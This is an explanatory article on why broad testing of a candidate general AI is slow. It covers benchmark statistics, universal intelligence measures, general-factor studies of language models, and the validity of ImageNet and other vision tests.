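# Testing a candidate general intelligence across many kinds of task: why broad evaluation is slow

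## What a test of general intelligence has to show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that performs at human level or better across most kinds of cognitive task. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard.

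Calling a system AGI is a claim about the breadth of its abilities as well as their level. "Levels of AGI", a scheme from researchers at Google DeepMind, rates a system on performance (how it compares with people at a given task) and generality (the range of tasks on which it reaches a set standard). *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) repeats the scheme's example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo ranks near the top for performance but still counts as narrow. More wins at Go would not change the narrow rating, because evidence of generality has to come from other tasks.

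Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can do many more kinds of task than AlphaGo, but their abilities are uneven. When Hendrycks and colleagues scored OpenAI's GPT-5 on ten abilities in 2025, it got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. A tester who looked only at the mathematics would have misjudged the system.

How broad a test must be depends on the definition of general intelligence. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, checked whether five families of definition support the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the definitions based on task performance supported it. Three other families did not, and the result for the economic family was unclear without evidence that AI was replacing labour. One author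 did all the scoring, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts carry limited weight, but the underlying observation that these definitions measure different things is harder to dismiss.

Some researchers reject human intelligence as the standard. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human cognition is not general either, and points to the speed of adaptation to new tasks as a clearer measure. That would change what testers record on each task, but they would still have to decide which new tasks to try and how varied the selection must be.

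### The terms of a test

A *candidate* is an AI system that someone claims, or might claim, has general intelligence. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has been one since September 2026. Testers can group a candidate's possible tasks into *task families* according to how they test them. Recognising images is one family and driving is another. Testers commonly test a family with a *benchmark*, a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule. Each question, image or task in it is an *item*.

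SWE-bench Verified is a programming benchmark with 500 items from 12 software projects. Each item is a report of a real problem in the code. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a repair succeeds only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that already passed.

A language model alone cannot open a file or run a program. The *harness* is the software that gives the model prompts, tools and memory during a test. Some writers say "scaffold" instead, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) criticizes how people mix up such terms. Anthropic calls this software the agent harness, to distinguish it from the evaluation harness, which supplies the test items and grades the results. The same model can score differently in different harnesses. Burnell and colleagues say that crediting the model with the difference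 is like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent.

"Human level" requires a *human baseline*, the measured performance of people on the same tasks, and the result depends heavily on which people are chosen. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the AI system. The "Levels of AGI" scheme uses skilled adults and sets its "Competent" level at their 50th percentile. The two baselines may be similar for everyday reading, but they must differ widely in medicine because most people who finished school can't diagnose a disease. Outscoring them there shows very little about how a candidate compares with doctors.

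A benchmark can also become *saturated*, meaning that the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators of the most advanced models to pay special attention to saturation. It can happen quickly. Anthropic reports that language models' scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40% to over 80% in one year.

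### The margin of error in a score

A benchmark contains a small part of the questions that someone could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats its items as a random sample from a much larger, unseen pool, and the score as an estimate of how the candidate would do on the whole pool. As with an opinion poll, the estimate has a margin of error. If a candidate gets a share *p* of *n* items right, and the items are independent of one another, the standard error is

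√( *p* (1 − *p*) / *n* )

and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score.

Suppose a candidate answers 90 of 100 items correctly. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points, so the margin is 5.9 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from 84.1% to 95.9%. With 9,000 correct out of 10,000, the margin falls to 0.6 of a point and the interval runs from 89.4% to 90.6%. A hundred times as many items gives only ten times the precision, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items. If people average 88% on the same pool, only the longer test is precise enough to show that the candidate beats them, provided that the human average is also measured precisely.

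The simple formula gives intervals that are somewhat too narrow on small benchmarks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with known true scores. At 100 items, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time. One of the alternatives they recommend is the Wilson interval (1927), which gives 82.6% to 94.5% for 90 correct out of 100. The two methods differ most visibly at the top of the scale, where a candidate with 100 out of 100 gets a margin of zero from the simple formula but a Wilson interval that extends down to 96.3%.

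A test score is less precise when the items resemble one another. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on school problems built from templates, each with many variants, and compared ways of choosing 100 problems. The standard deviation of the score between draws was 2.7 points with one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten variants from each of 10 templates. The simple formula produced intervals of about the same width in both cases, but in the second case they contained the true score only about half the time.

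A test with ten thousand images can measure a candidate's skill with similar images to within a percentage point, but it does not measure how well the candidate drives. The margin of error applies only to the pool the items came from. A large number of items is therefore weak evidence of generality unless the items also come from many task families.

Repeating a test is a poor substitute for adding new items. Language models often answer the same question differently each time, and repeated runs average out that variation. In Miller's worked example, answering every item twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Repeats take computing time, whereas people usually have to write and check new items.

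### Why broad testing might have to be slow

The case for thinking that nobody can test a candidate AGI quickly rests on four premises:

1. General intelligence covers many task families, so a test of it must cover many too.
2. Some of these families do not allow a quick test.
3. Someone must combine the results from different families before anyone can judge the claim.
4. The candidate is itself made of many parts, and its developers can change them.

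In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) support the premise about breadth. They argue that evaluators should measure performance across a wide range of tasks and stop looking for an underlying quality called intelligence. They also doubt that any fixed set of tasks stays representative. If they are right, the list of families would need revision as the uses of AI change.

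Breadth alone, however, adds more to the cost of testing than to its elapsed time, the calendar time from the start of a test to a usable result. An organisation with enough staff and computers can test ten task families side by side. If nine take a day and the tenth takes two years, the whole set takes two years, as long as the tenth would take alone. Most of the argument therefore depends on whether slow families exist and whether testers can reach a verdict without them.

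A verdict has to wait for the slowest family of tasks because it combines results from all of them, though this affects favourable and unfavourable verdicts differently. Burnell and colleagues divide human cognition into ten faculties and hold that a system which lags behind people in even one of them cannot match the generality of human intelligence. On that view, a single quick test may be enough to reject a claim of general intelligence, while accepting it requires all ten results. Definitions that require only "most" tasks are more lenient, but testers who use them have to say which results they can do without. The way results are combined also matters, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the arithmetic mean for hiding weak areas. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-5 a total score of 57%, which hides its zero for memory storage.

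Changes to the candidate are a particular problem for slow tests. If its developers replace the model halfway through a two-year trial, the result applies to a system they no longer offer. Testers must then repeat the trial or justify extending the old result to the new version.

"Number of components" can mean two things. Hendrycks and colleagues use "components" for the ten abilities to be tested, while Burnell and colleagues use it for the parts of the system under test, such as the model and its tools. Adding abilities means more tests of the same system, but adding parts creates more versions of the system that might need testing. If five parts each come in two versions, there are 32 combinations, and testing every combination on ten abilities would take 320 tests. Burnell and colleagues recommend evaluating the system as a whole, which would take only ten tests as long as no part changes.

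### Where the time goes

Delay can enter when people build a test, when they run it, while they wait for outcomes, and when they judge the answers.

Building a test can take a lot of expert labour. Bowyer and colleagues cite CUAD, a benchmark on understanding contracts, for which law students and experienced attorneys labelled 510 documents at an estimated cost of about $2 million. They also cite FrontierMath, a set of around 300 mathematics problems that involved more than 60 mathematicians. Much of this delay is avoidable for any one candidate, because builders can make a benchmark before the candidate exists and reuse it until it saturates.

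Running a test takes computing time, which evaluators can shorten by paying to run many items at once. It also takes some human preparation. The International Network warns that evaluators can seriously misjudge a model's abilities unless they first try different ways of drawing them out, such as adjusting prompts that the model misinterpreted.

Money does less to shorten the wait for outcomes than to shorten any other part of testing. A tester can enrol more patients or put more cars on the road to collect observations faster, but nobody can learn this year whether a patient will be alive in five years, or score a forecast of next year's election before the election is held.

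Grading answers can be almost instant or very slow, depending on the method. Anthropic describes grading by computer code as fast and cheap but liable to reject valid answers that come in an unexpected form. Human experts remain its standard of quality, though they are slow and expensive. Language models can grade free-form answers at a speed in between, but they need regular checks against human judgement. The International Network warns that automated grading also favours abilities that a machine can score easily, so testers may end up measuring a proxy for the ability they set out to study.

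These delays differ from one kind of task to another. Testers measure image recognition on fixed sets of pictures that people have already labeled correctly. Testing driving requires observing systems in use over a great many miles of real road, because serious crashes are rare. Medicine requires controlled trials, which compare patients whose care includes the AI system with similar patients whose care does not. For forecasting, the candidate must make predictions before an event, and testers can score them only once the outcome is known.

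## How many abilities a broad test must sample

Leaving out driving, medicine and forecasting would save a tester years, but it is safe only if results on quicker tasks predict results on these slow ones. The size of a broad test therefore depends on how many distinct abilities general intelligence includes and how strongly they are correlated.

### Every task a computer could set

The most inclusive answer counts every possible task. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, begin with an informal definition: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in many kinds of environment. The *agent* is the system under test. An *environment* is anything it can act in, such as a coin-guessing game or a chess match. At each step the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number for how well things are going, and the agent responds with an action. They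 then define the universal intelligence of an agent as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set *E*. The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- *E* contains every environment that a computer program can describe and that pays out a total reward of at most 1.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
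- *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total, and it halves with every extra bit.

An environment of ten bits has a weight of about one thousandth, and one of twenty bits about one millionth. The weights cannot all be equal, because *E* is infinite and equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best one to try. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A more complicated formula also fits them and gives 58 as the fifth number, but intelligence tests count 10 as correct. Under Legg and Hutter's weights, an agent that prefers simple explanations does well on average.

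An environment's weight depends on the length of its description, not on its difficulty. Go has very simple rules but is hard to play well, and a complicated environment can be easy, for example if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

The measure gives specialists sensibly low scores. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue earns a high reward at chess, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue earns little reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward, because that program can learn a little in almost any environment.

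However, nobody can compute Υ exactly. Finding *K*(μ) requires proving that no program shorter than the best one found describes the same environment. Some of those shorter programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. Legg (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, calls the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a long calculation can approach the value, but we can't tell how close it is. The weights also depend on the programming language used to describe the environments. Changing the language can reverse the ranking of two agents, although Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent ones.

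### A version that testers can run

Legg and Hutter suggested generating environments at random and averaging an agent's results over them. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) found several faults in that plan. The 16 or so simplest environments carry about 95% of the weight, so a random sample would consist almost entirely of trivial tasks. Many environments give the same reward whatever the agent does, so including them doesn't help distinguish good agents from bad ones. An agent brilliant at hard tasks but careless at simple ones would also get a low score.

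Their alternative is an "anytime" test, which an examiner can stop at any moment and which becomes more precise the longer it runs. They admit only environments in which the agent's actions can always still affect its rewards, and in which random behaviour earns zero on average. They also replace *K* with a computable measure of complexity that takes account of how long a program runs. The test then goes as follows:

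1. It starts at the lowest level of complexity, with a time slot of one microsecond.
2. The agent gets an environment of that level that it has not seen before, and acts in it until the slot ends. Its average reward lies between −1 and 1.
3. The level of complexity changes in proportion to the reward. A reward of 1 raises the level by half, and a reward of −1 cuts it by half.
4. The time slot grows by half, and the next round begins.
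5. When the examiner stops the test, the agent's score is the average of its rewards over all the rounds.

Under this rule, the slot grows to more than one second after 35 rounds, and those 35 rounds together take less than three seconds. At any later point, the whole test has lasted about three times as long as its latest slot, so watching an agent for an hour in a single environment requires about three hours of testing.

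Hernández-Orallo and Dowe require environments to react immediately, which rules out any test in which the agent waits hours to see the result of an action. Their method therefore finds an agent's level quickly only among tasks with quick feedback.

Early trials were also discouraging. The anYnt project worked on the test from September 2009 to December 2011. Its web page, *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, lists studies in which people got scores similar to those of Q-learning, a simple program that learns from rewards. Q-learning is not generally intelligent, so the prototype had not put people and machines on a common scale.

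### Lists of human abilities

Dhar and colleagues want to measure broad performance as an average over tasks, as in Legg and Hutter's formula, but they leave the choice of tasks open. They add that the average alone can mislead, because two systems may have the same average even though one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other fails on trivial ones. So they also measure how success is spread across levels of difficulty. One way to choose the tasks is to begin with what psychologists know about people.

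Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory arranges human mental abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning about new problems in the middle, and narrow abilities such as induction or scanning a scene at the bottom. Psychologists derived this structure from more than a century of *factor analysis*, a statistical method used to look for a few underlying dimensions behind the correlations among many tests. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, almost all major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow the theory, openly or implicitly.

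Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities from this theory. They weight each one at 10% to favour breadth, so a system that met their human standard in all ten would have an "AGI Score" of 100%. Each ability has smaller parts. General knowledge, for example, consists of common sense, science, social science, history and culture, at 2% each.

| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
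|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples instead of supplying a fixed benchmark. Testers then score a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. They can replace items that have become too easy, which protects the score from saturation. However, two testers may choose different items and reach different totals for the same system.

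Between GPT-4 and GPT-5 the total rose by 30 points. On-the-spot reasoning rose by seven points, but the two long-term memory scores and the speed score did not change. If a single underlying ability controlled all ten abilities, a gain this large should have raised every score. However, two models from one company are limited evidence, and the scale is so coarse that it could miss small improvements.

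Other researchers have drawn up the list differently. The 2023 "Levels of AGI" scheme by Morris and colleagues does not depend on a particular theory of human abilities. The list of faculties by Burnell and colleagues also has ten entries, but this agreement does not show that ten is the right number, because both lists start from human cognition and the divisions that suit people may not suit machines.

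A list of mental abilities also omits much of what people mean by competence. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge. Their list includes image recognition, as part of visual processing, but not driving, medical practice or forecasting. A candidate could score 100% without being tested on driving or treating patients. How well such a score would predict performance on those tasks depends on how strongly abilities correlate in AI systems.

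### Whether abilities move together in AI systems

The psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a *general factor*, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. In human data, this dimension typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation. Researchers have since run the same kind of analysis on AI models, using benchmarks in place of mental tests.

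In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected scores for 39 language models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the possible scores were missing, so his main analysis used 19 models that had results on the same five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, programming, science and two levels of mathematics. A single dimension explained 90% of the variation in these models' scores.

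Some of that figure arises because models have improved at everything over time, which makes any two benchmarks look related. When Krakauer subtracted the trend over time from each benchmark, the first dimension still explained 77%, and the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.71. A model that was better than others of its date on one benchmark therefore tended to be better on the rest.

The pattern may be weakening. On four of the benchmarks, the first dimension explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the following six months, and 64% among four later ones. Krakauer connects the decline with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before answering. He acknowledges that four models are too few to establish this. Saturation could produce a similar decline, because scores bunched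 near the maximum leave little variation to correlate.

Krakauer also subtracts the general factor and examines the correlations that remain. They average −0.24 and most are negative, which he interprets as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor. The average is weak evidence for this, because when five benchmarks contribute about equally to a factor, as they do here, subtracting it makes the remaining correlations average about −0.25 whatever the models are like. The few positive correlations are more informative. Harder mathematics remains correlated with advanced science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53).

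Studies with more models also find a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. The paper interprets this as a sign of a general capability, but also of a limitation in current testing, since many popular benchmarks measure much the same thing. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that explained 66% of the variation. Krakauer reports that they preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence.

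*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 study of 29 models on HELM, a collection of language tasks, which found three related abilities: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension explained the most, 33% of the variation that the tasks had in common, but its correlations with the other two were only 0.43 and 0.51. The methods and benchmarks differ too much between studies to compare their percentages directly, but in the larger and more recent studies one dimension explains most of the differences between models.

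They do not establish why scores rise together. In the 2023 study, the comprehension score correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the values adjusted in training, so larger models may simply be better at most things. Developers also train their models on overlapping internet text and tune them with well-known benchmarks in mind, which could raise scores across tests without any general ability.

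*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) contains the strongest version of this objection. It attributes any general factor in language models to their training data, their design, the wording of prompts and how the software splits text into pieces, and denies any connection with the human factor. It presents this as a theorem, but the formula only names the four influences, without giving their sizes.

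In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out that tests will correlate if they draw on overlapping sets of many small skills, even when no single ability lies behind the tests. His argument applies easily to language models, because nearly all their benchmarks require reading, following instructions and recalling facts.

A tester who wants to skip slow tasks needs to know what causes the correlations, because the cause determines how far they extend. If models do well on both law and chemistry questions because they have read about both, their scores on one are a reasonable guide to their scores on the other, but there is no reason to expect the same models to drive well. All of these studies used benchmarks for language models, which are relatively quick to run, and none included driving records or results from patients.

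Correlations can be modest even among language benchmarks. After Krakauer removed the time trend, the correlation between school arithmetic and advanced science was only 0.47. Dhar and colleagues compared models on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and on LMArena, where people choose between two models' answers. The models that did better on the puzzles were not always the ones people preferred.

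### From correlations to a number of tests

Given an average correlation, testers can estimate how many task families they need with the Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists use to decide how long a test should be. Suppose that every family's scores have the same spread, set to 1, and that any two families correlate at *r*. A candidate's score in each family then has a part that all the families have in common, with variance *r*, and a part specific to that family, with variance 1 − *r*. Averaging over *k* families leaves the common part unchanged but reduces the variance of the specific part to (1 − *r*)/*k*. The reliability of the average is the common part's share of the total variance:

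reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

A reliability of 0.8 means that four-fifths of the variation in the average comes from what the families have in common. If the families correlate at 0.5, four are enough, since 4 × 0.5 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. If they correlate at 0.1, the tester needs 36, since 36 × 0.1 / (1 + 35 × 0.1) = 3.6 / 4.5 = 0.8. The table also includes two of Krakauer's averages and treats each benchmark as a separate family, which is generous because all of them are language tests.

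| Average correlation | Families needed for 0.8 | Families needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 (five benchmarks, time trend removed) | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.43 (four benchmarks, four recent models) | 6 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 36 | 81 |

When the correlation between abilities is low, small changes in it greatly change the number of abilities a test must sample. The evidence is poorest in this range, because nobody has measured how results on language benchmarks correlate with results in medicine or driving for a large group of systems.

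A reliable average is also not enough to support a claim of general intelligence. High reliability means that candidates would rank in much the same order on a different set of families from the same pool, but it does not show that the top candidate has reached human level in any particular family.

The formula assumes that each family correlates equally with every other, and that any of them can stand in for one the tester leaves out. Driving may violate this assumption, because it combines vision with continuous control of a vehicle, under time pressure and among other people. Much of that skill may have little to do with answering questions.

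Suppose that scores on nine families of language tests correlate at 0.5 with one another but at only 0.1 with driving scores. Their average has a reliability of 0.9, but its correlation with driving is 0.1 / √(0.5 + 0.5/9), or about 0.13. Even with an unlimited number of language tests, the correlation would rise only to 0.14, and the average would account for 2% of the variance in systems' driving scores.

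## Image recognition: fixed test sets that run fast and are slow to validate

If language tests are a poor guide to other task families, testers have to measure those families directly. Image recognition is the easiest to start with, because the correct answers exist before the test begins and testers don't have to wait for an outcome.

The best-known test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people sorted into 1,000 categories, such as computer mouse or suspension bridge. Developers train a model on one part of the collection and hold the rest back. The model assigns a category to each held-out image, and a program compares its answers with the labels. *Top-1 accuracy* is the share of images on which the model's first answer matches the label, and *top-5 accuracy* is the share on which any of its top five answers does. The official test set has 100,000 images, but its labels are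 not public, so most researchers use a separate "validation set" of 50,000 images.

Running the test is quick. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) compared ten models on the validation set, and each experiment took between about ten minutes and 72 hours. The result is also precise, because with 50,000 items the margin of error on a score of 90% is about a quarter of a percentage point.

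### Where the time goes

Most of the work comes before the run. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated ImageNet's original procedure to build a second test set:

1. They searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for candidate images of each category, uploaded at around the same time as the originals.
2. They showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, grids of 48 candidate images and asked them to select those that belonged to a given category.
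3. At least ten workers judged each image. The share who selected it is its *selection frequency*.
4. For each category, they drew ten images whose selection frequencies resembled those of the original test images, which gave 10,000 images in total.
5. They reviewed the images by hand and removed incorrect ones.

Measuring human accuracy adds work, because few adults can tell a thousand categories apart without practice. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) relied mainly on expert annotators who first learned to recognise many of the categories. The annotators saw each test image next to a list of all 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each category. One annotator had a top-5 error rate of 5.1% on images where GoogLeNet, a leading program of the time, had 6.8%. Another had 12.0% on images where GoogLeNet had 5.8%. Whether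 GoogLeNet had reached human level therefore depended on which annotator it was compared with.

### The same test, built twice

Recht and colleagues tested whether years of competition on the same images had inflated the scores. Every model they tried did worse on a new test set, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The margin of error on 10,000 images is at most one point, so chance cannot explain the drop.

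If developers had merely tuned their models to the old images, the newest models should have gained little on the new ones. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. The two scores lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

Each point gained on the old test set thus came with slightly more than a point on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. This is good evidence that the improvements were real, although reuse of the old set could still have raised every model's score on it by the same amount.

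A better explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. Recht and colleagues built two more test sets from the same pool of candidates, with stricter requirements for selection frequency.

| Choice of images | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 for every image | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
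| The ten most often selected per category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets came from Flickr and passed the same manual review, yet average accuracy differed by 14 points between them. The models' ranking held when the images changed, but their absolute scores shifted. This is a serious problem for a claim of human-level ability, because comparing models with people requires absolute scores. Testers can reduce the problem by measuring people on the same images as the candidate.

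### How many labels are wrong

Hand-checking 50,000 labels is expensive, so Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, first used an algorithm to find labels that a trained model's predictions contradicted. It flagged 5,440 validation images. Five crowd workers looked at each one, and the label counted as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it. By this rule, 2,916 labels were wrong, about 6% of the whole set. The true number could be higher because nobody checked the unflagged images. The workers agreed on a different single label for only 1,428 of the 2,916 images. The rest showed several categories, showed neither of the suggested ones, or divided the workers.

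Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of the models. On the mislabelled images alone, however, larger models reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones and predicted the correct ones less often. Part of the larger models' high scores came from learning systematic labelling mistakes.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabelled ImageNet's validation images for *Are we done with ImageNet?* by asking people to accept or reject categories that several models had proposed for each image. They found that gains on the original labels had come to predict gains on the new labels less well, though the link remained significant. Some recent models agreed with the new labels more often than the original labels did. For these models, a closer match with the original labels is no longer clear evidence of better recognition.

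Volkov and colleagues went further and relabelled the validation set from scratch. Seven trained annotators drew a box around every prominent object from the 1,000 categories. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. In 8.3% of the images, the object belonged to a different category, and 3.8% showed no object from any of the categories. A third of all images had more than one correct label.

The plan was to write the instructions once and then apply them, but the annotators kept finding cases that the instructions didn't cover, such as whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face. Each revision affected images they had already finished, and a second round of checking was still in progress at publication. The original labels date from 2012, and the relabelling appeared fourteen years later.

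The new labels also change the comparison between OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.4 and EVA-02, a specialised model trained on ImageNet. The table leaves out images with no valid category.

| Validation images | GPT-5.4 | EVA-02 |
|---|---|---|
| All, scored with the original labels | 72.5% | 91.3% |
| All, scored with the new labels | 77.6% | 91.4% |
| One category present, original label right | 80.9% | 96.9% |
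| One category present, original label wrong | 46.1% | 35.6% |

EVA-02 scores far higher than GPT-5.4 on images whose original label was right, but more than ten points lower on images whose original label was wrong, probably because it was trained on labels with similar faults. GPT-5.4 also improves under the new labels partly because any correct label now counts when an image has several.

Even careful audits disagree about how many of the original labels are wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports 11.1% according to the labels from Volkov and colleagues, but 15.7% according to those from Beyer and colleagues. The two sets of labels agree on whether the original was right for only 86% of images. A sampling error of a quarter of a point matters little compared with that disagreement.

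### Ordinary objects in unusual positions

Photographs on the web tend to show objects in typical settings, so a model can score well partly by recognising a kitchen and guessing that the object in it is a teapot. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues removed such clues in *ObjectNet* (2019) by paying people to photograph objects in their own homes, following instructions that set the background, rotation and viewpoint at random. The dataset has 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet. On those 113, models trained on ImageNet showed a 40–45% drop in performance.

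Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, objected that the comparison mixed up two tasks, because many ObjectNet pictures show several objects and a model trained to name a single object may name the wrong one. Barbu and colleagues describe the objects as largely centred and unobstructed, which makes clutter a less likely explanation for the whole drop. Wrong labels do not explain it either, since Volkov and colleagues estimate at least 436 among the 11,916 images they could compare, or about 3.7%. ObjectNet is therefore fairly strong evidence that a high ImageNet score depends on the conditions in which people usually photograph things.

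### Many kinds of picture in one test

Two benchmarks tried to measure breadth within vision. One was the Visual Decathlon Challenge, also known as the Visual Domain Decathlon, which Rebuffi, Bilen and Vedaldi introduced in *Learning multiple visual domains with residual adapters* (2017). It combines ten existing collections, including ImageNet, aircraft, flowers, traffic signs, handwritten characters and human actions. Its score rewards methods that beat a baseline on all ten. *Incremental Learning Through Deep Adaptation* (2017) describes a method that had a slightly higher score than Rebuffi and colleagues' method but slightly lower average accuracy, so the ranking of the two depended on the scoring rule.

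*A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues, 2019) presents a benchmark that measures how well a model adapts to new visual tasks from few examples. It has 19 tasks in three groups: natural photographs, specialised images such as medical scans, and structured tasks that depend on the layout of a scene. In the common version, a model learns each task from 1,000 labelled images. Developers may not use the test tasks in the model's earlier training.

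According to *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), the smallest task has 711 test images and the largest has 73,728, yet each counts equally in the final average. At 90% accuracy, their margins of error are 2.2 points and 0.2 points, respectively. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) compared 32 models on all 19 tasks and concluded that the choice of tasks could decide which model wins.

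Adding tasks of this type is fairly easy because researchers have already published the images and labels. *An Evolutionary Approach to Dynamic Introduction of Tasks in Large-scale Multitask Learning* (Gesmundo and Dean, 2022) describes one system that handled 69 public image classification tasks. It trained on each task separately and could add new parts for each. A system can therefore cover many visual tasks and still be unable to handle one its developers did not prepare it for.

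### What current models still fail to see

General-purpose models now do very well on picture questions that require expert knowledge. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives a score of 92.8% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images. It also cites an experiment in which a model scored 42.9% on MMMU without seeing the images, so some of a high score may come from knowledge and good guessing.

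Researchers have responded with visual tests that need little knowledge and that people find easy. Some compare models with children, aged 3 to 12 in BabyVision and 6 to 7 in *KidVis* (2026). *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, October 2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, where people average 88.9%. GPT-4o, released 15 months before GPT-5, had scored 43.8%. On IntPhys 2, which tests whether a model can tell physically possible videos from impossible ones, the best models did only slightly better than chance.

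Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the newest results in *HumanSightBench*. They tested eight models on 2,876 questions about images, using only questions that three annotators had all answered correctly. A model got credit if any of its three attempts was right.

| Ability | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Best of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing lines | 28.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Recognising mirrored patterns | 50.0% | 79.7% | 79.7% |
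| Reading text as written | 16.8% | 45.3% | 45.3% |
| Counting | 10.7% | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| **All questions** | **37.2%** | **65.6%** | **65.6%** |

One question was how many rings in a picture had the same colour as a marked ring. The correct answer was 106, but in an earlier round of testing Astra answered 56, 78 and 121. Progress between the two OpenAI models is still large but uneven, with Astra gaining 56 points at tracing lines and only 17 at counting.

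These scores exaggerate the gap between models and people in everyday use. Su and colleagues kept questions that the annotators could answer and then removed those that models already answered reliably, and both steps widen the measured gap. The annotators could also zoom in on the original images, while some models received resized versions.

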